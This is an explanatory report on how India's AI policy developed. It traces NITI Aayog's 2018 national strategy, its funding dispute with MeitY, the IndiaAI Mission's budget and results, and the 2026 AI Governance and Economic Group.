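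Press reports put more weight on China, which had published a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Entrackr wrote that the Indian government did not want to fall behind, and Analytics India Magazine wrote that news of China's growing commitment had led to the Kumar panel. Kartik Hosanagar, a professor at the Wharton School, said in the World Economic Forum article that China had "arguably" set the example for India. The strategy paper also cited AI plans from the United States, Britain, France and Japan. Concern about China may well have made the government hurry, but competition from abroad does not explain why NITI Aayog got the task, because it was an equally good reason to give the task to MeitY or to fund the Task Force's mission.

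## Did NITI Aayog go on to lead India's AI policy?

NITI Aayog wrote India's AI strategy, but MeitY ended up running the national programme and now leads on policy too. NITI Aayog published the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* as a discussion paper in June 2018, four months after the Budget speech. In the introduction, Kant described a three-part approach: trying out AI in areas such as farming and health, writing a national strategy, and working with outside experts and companies.

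The strategy focused on five sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. NITI Aayog chose them because it expected AI to bring social benefits there that companies would not deliver alone. In farming, for example, it argued that private efforts might be neither profitable nor efficient without sustained government help. It accepted that India was some way behind in AI technology. It wanted the country to adapt existing technology to Indian needs while building research at home, and then to offer the results to other developing countries.

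NITI Aayog proposed two kinds of research centre. Centres of Research Excellence (COREs) would do basic research at leading institutes such as the IITs, at a cost of Rs 50–100 crore each. International Centres for Transformational AI (ICTAIs) would turn research into products for the five sectors. Each ICTAI would need Rs 200–500 crore over its first five years, partly from companies. A separate company, with most of its managers from the private sector, would choose and oversee the ICTAIs.

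The Department of Science and Technology had already planned a four-tier structure for research under its cyber-physical systems mission. NITI Aayog saw advantages in that plan but wanted something simpler, so it merged the department's four tiers into two.

All the centres would share a cloud computing platform called AIRAWAT. NITI Aayog wanted it to have 100 petaflops of AI computing power (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), like Japan's ABCI supercomputer. Other proposals included a national marketplace for data and AI models, retraining for workers, and an ethics council at each CORE. In 2021, NITI Aayog published two papers on Responsible AI, one on principles and the other on putting them into practice.

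Kant wrote that the 2018 paper "consciously avoided" details of execution and cost, because the recommendations needed wider consultation. He called it an "essential pre-read" for a strategy still to come. The omission was reasonable for a discussion paper, but it left open who would run the programme and who would pay for it.

In December 2018 a member of the Rajya Sabha asked whether NITI Aayog had initiated the national programme. The planning minister said it had, citing the discussion paper as evidence, according to the Ministry of Planning's *Efforts in area of artificial intelligence* (2018). If publishing a paper was enough, NITI Aayog had already done what Jaitley asked, but it wanted to do much more.

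### The dispute with MeitY

In January 2019 MeitY said it would set up a national AI centre by July. The next month Piyush Goyal, then finance minister, announced that the centre would be the hub for a group of centres of excellence, and that the government had identified nine priority areas. He did not say who would carry out the plan. Alawadhi and Roychoudhury reported in *National artificial intelligence unit stuck for lack of anchor department* that the plan had stalled by June because no department was clearly in charge.

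By then the press was reporting that NITI Aayog had circulated a Cabinet note asking for Rs 7,500 crore. *Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal*, by Roychoudhury and Alawadhi, reports that the money would cover three years. The request was about six times what the commerce ministry's Task Force had wanted for five years.

NITI Aayog planned five COREs and 20 ICTAIs as well as AIRAWAT. At the prices in the 2018 paper, the centres alone would have cost between Rs 4,250 crore and Rs 10,500 crore, so the request was roughly in line with the strategy. But in the paper, NITI Aayog had expected companies to share the cost of the ICTAIs, and had spread it over five years.

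The Expenditure Finance Committee, on which NITI Aayog sits, reportedly cleared Rs 7,000 crore. MeitY had sent the same committee a separate proposal for Rs 400 crore, according to *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles* (Hunt, 2019), which drew on the Economic Times. MeitY planned to launch a national AI portal, develop applications and test AI in health and education. The Rs 7,000 crore programme still needed the Cabinet's approval because of its size.

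NITI Aayog could argue that it had the Budget mandate, had written the strategy and had worked out how to implement it. Its plan was also far more ambitious than MeitY's. MeitY's case has to be inferred, but it was an operating ministry with its own digital programmes and had announced an AI centre before NITI Aayog's funding request became public. The two plans overlapped in health and education, so the government risked paying twice for similar work.

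MeitY had the better claim to run the programme. NITI Aayog's 2015 objectives suited it to writing a strategy, and it had little experience of managing anything like 25 research centres and a supercomputer. One of its officials later told the Economic Times that it "does not get into implementation of programmes or projects", apart from a few such as the Atal Innovation Mission. But MeitY's Rs 400 crore would have paid for only a small part of the strategy.

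By the end of October 2019 the government had set up a committee under K. VijayRaghavan, its principal scientific adviser, to sort out the overlap. The other members were NITI Aayog's chief executive and the secretaries of MeitY and the Department of Science and Technology. Hunt reported, again citing the Economic Times, that the committee would decide what each agency should do. A senior NITI Aayog official denied any tension with MeitY, saying "We work together to take India forward."

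That is hard to reconcile with the other reports. In September, Roychoudhury and Alawadhi had written that a long-standing "tiff" between the two organisations was delaying the AI centre. They also described VijayRaghavan's group differently, as a task force that would identify projects where the government could use AI. The group may have had both jobs, or the government may have changed its purpose as the dispute continued.

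On 11 December 2019, eighteen months after the strategy paper came out, two members of the Lok Sabha asked how far NITI Aayog had got with implementing it. The planning minister replied that details of the implementation mechanism "are being finalised", according to the Ministry of Planning's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

The minister said that the Department of Science and Technology would follow the strategy's recommendations in the AI part of its cyber-physical systems mission. This was a success for NITI Aayog, although the programme belonged to another department. He also listed organisations in Britain, Japan, Singapore and Australia with which NITI Aayog was sharing knowledge on AI.

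MeitY won the dispute in 2020, according to unnamed government sources in an Economic Times story, which Communications Today reproduced as *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning*. An official said MeitY would implement the AI mission and NITI Aayog would help with "planning and support". MeitY would also bring the government's existing centres of excellence in AI and related fields into the mission.

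MeitY had won control of the programme and was already drafting a new proposal, with a budget "close" to the one its rival, NITI Aayog, had wanted. The official expected the proposal to go to the Cabinet soon.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The Cabinet did not approve a national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, until 7 March 2024, more than three years after that decision and six years after the Budget speech. The mission has a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years. IndiaAI, a division under MeitY, runs it, according to PIB, the government's press office.

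The mission's budget averages about Rs 2,070 crore a year, less than the Rs 2,500 crore a year that NITI Aayog reportedly sought in 2019, even before adjusting for inflation. NITI Aayog's request was therefore less extravagant than it looked next to MeitY's Rs 400 crore.

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) includes the budget breakdown that MeitY gave Parliament. Most parts of the mission have a rough counterpart in the 2018 strategy.

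| Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Budget, Rs crore | Closest idea in the 2018 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563 | AIRAWAT |
| Innovation centre for Indian AI models | 1,971 | COREs, and ambitious projects such as tools for Indian languages |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,943 | Wider use of AI by start-ups and other companies |
| Skills | 883 | Retraining and new courses |
| Applications | 689 | ICTAIs |
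| Datasets | 200 | National marketplace for data and models |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | Ethics councils and data protection |
| Overheads | 103 | – |

The resemblance does not prove that MeitY worked from NITI Aayog's paper, since almost any national AI plan would include computing, data and skills. MeitY did give some direct evidence of influence when the Standing Committee asked which sectors AI would affect most. It began its answer with the 2018 strategy and listed NITI Aayog's five sectors. But when IndiaAI launched its first innovation challenge in August 2024, it kept only agriculture and healthcare from that list and added governance, help for people with learning disabilities, and climate change and disasters.

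AIRAWAT also survived, but under the National Supercomputing Mission rather than NITI Aayog. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary of the government's approach to AI, lists it among the mission's machines in operation.

MeitY has been slow to spend the mission's money. It spent Rs 19.24 crore in 2024–25, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). The government cut the 2025–26 budget from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore and allotted Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if MeitY spends both amounts in full, it will have used less than a fifth of the five-year total after three financial years.

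The mission has still produced results, especially in computing. It aimed to provide 10,000 GPUs, the chips used for most AI computing, and had 38,000 by December 2025. By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian AI models to support, approved subsidised computing for 237 projects, and counted 62 prototypes and 20 AI products in use, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). These figures measure activity more than benefit, but NITI Aayog's 2019 plan never got far enough to have any such figures.

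### Who makes AI policy now?

The 2020 decision gave MeitY the programme and left NITI Aayog a role in planning. MeitY has since taken the lead on policy too. In July 2025 it appointed a committee to draft guidelines on AI governance, and released them that November. The committee set out seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", and advised the government to rely mainly on existing laws and amend them where they left gaps.

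In its February 2026 summary of the guidelines, PIB called MeitY an "apex ministry" for developing AI policy and NITI Aayog the "anchor institution" for the national AI strategy. NITI Aayog's work included coordination across sectors. But the committee that drafted the guidelines thought responsibilities were spread over too many agencies, and recommended a permanent group to coordinate them.

MeitY created that group two months later, on 13 April 2026, as the AI Governance and Economic Group. The MeitY minister chairs the group, his junior minister is vice-chair, and the ministry's secretary is the convener. NITI Aayog's chief executive is one of the other seven members, alongside the principal scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser, three departmental secretaries and a representative of the national security staff.

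Under MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), the group coordinates AI policy across ministries and regulators and develops India's strategy on AI governance. It must also plan the use of AI over the next ten years, sort possible uses into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", and prepare for the effects on jobs. MeitY has appointed an expert committee to advise the group, according to Digital India's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)*.

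NITI Aayog could have expected to do much of this work itself. Its founding resolution makes it responsible for designing long-term policy and providing a platform for resolving issues between departments, and Jaitley had asked it to direct the country's AI efforts. It can still influence the group, but only as one of ten members, and a ministry chairs and convenes the meetings.

One weakness of the group is that no state government has a seat, and neither do the health, education or agriculture ministries, although these are among the fields where the government most wants to use AI. Anna Roy's 2018 argument that nothing could happen without the states still applies. NITI Aayog might help, because its chief executive is the only member whose organisation has a standing council of chief ministers.

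The work on an AI law shows how far MeitY has taken over the lead. Soon after MeitY set up the group, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that it would push for a single legal framework covering the developers of large language models and chatbots. On 8 October 2026 the MeitY minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. Two weeks later he said that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold and that a law was now needed, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).

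This was a clear change from the previous year's guidelines, which had left new laws for the long term. The paper had still not been published by 6 December. MeitY blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, at a time of international concern about AI and encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

### What NITI Aayog still does

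NITI Aayog has continued to work on AI as a think tank. In 2025 it published reports on how AI could affect economic growth and jobs. In October 2026 its technology unit, the NITI Frontier Tech Hub, released a framework to help states plan for data centres, which house the computers that AI needs.

NITI Aayog wants states to treat data centres as strategic infrastructure, not just investment projects. It recommended common standards, guidance from the central government, and a method for weighing a project's economic benefits against the resources it would use, according to Rediff's *Why NITI Aayog Wants Data Centres Treated As Strategic Infrastructure* (2026). It also proposed a single online system for approvals, according to Hindustan Times' *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework, asks states to ensure sustainability* (2026).

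This is close to the job that the Cabinet gave NITI Aayog in 2015. States have to manage the power, water and land that data centres affect, and a state that has never dealt with a large data centre could use the advice. But NITI Aayog cannot make states adopt the framework, and it has no grants to offer those that do.

Modi has also used NITI Aayog to raise AI with the states. At the Governing Council's meeting in June 2026, he urged them to take up AI's opportunities while guarding against problems such as cyber fraud, according to Malik (2026) in *Modi calls on states to leverage AI, tackle cyber fraud*. He raised drug abuse, water conservation and the risk of El Niño at the same meeting.

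Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology still credits NITI Aayog with starting India's AI policy. In its March 2026 report, the committee traced AI's status as a "national priority" to the 2018 strategy. Kant had presented that paper as background reading for a future strategy, but the committee treats it as the strategy.

The same committee took evidence on AI in five hearings between January 2025 and January 2026. MeitY is one of the ministries it oversees, so it called MeitY's officials to all five. It also heard from many other parts of the government, including the tourism ministry and the sports department, but its list of witnesses does not include NITI Aayog.
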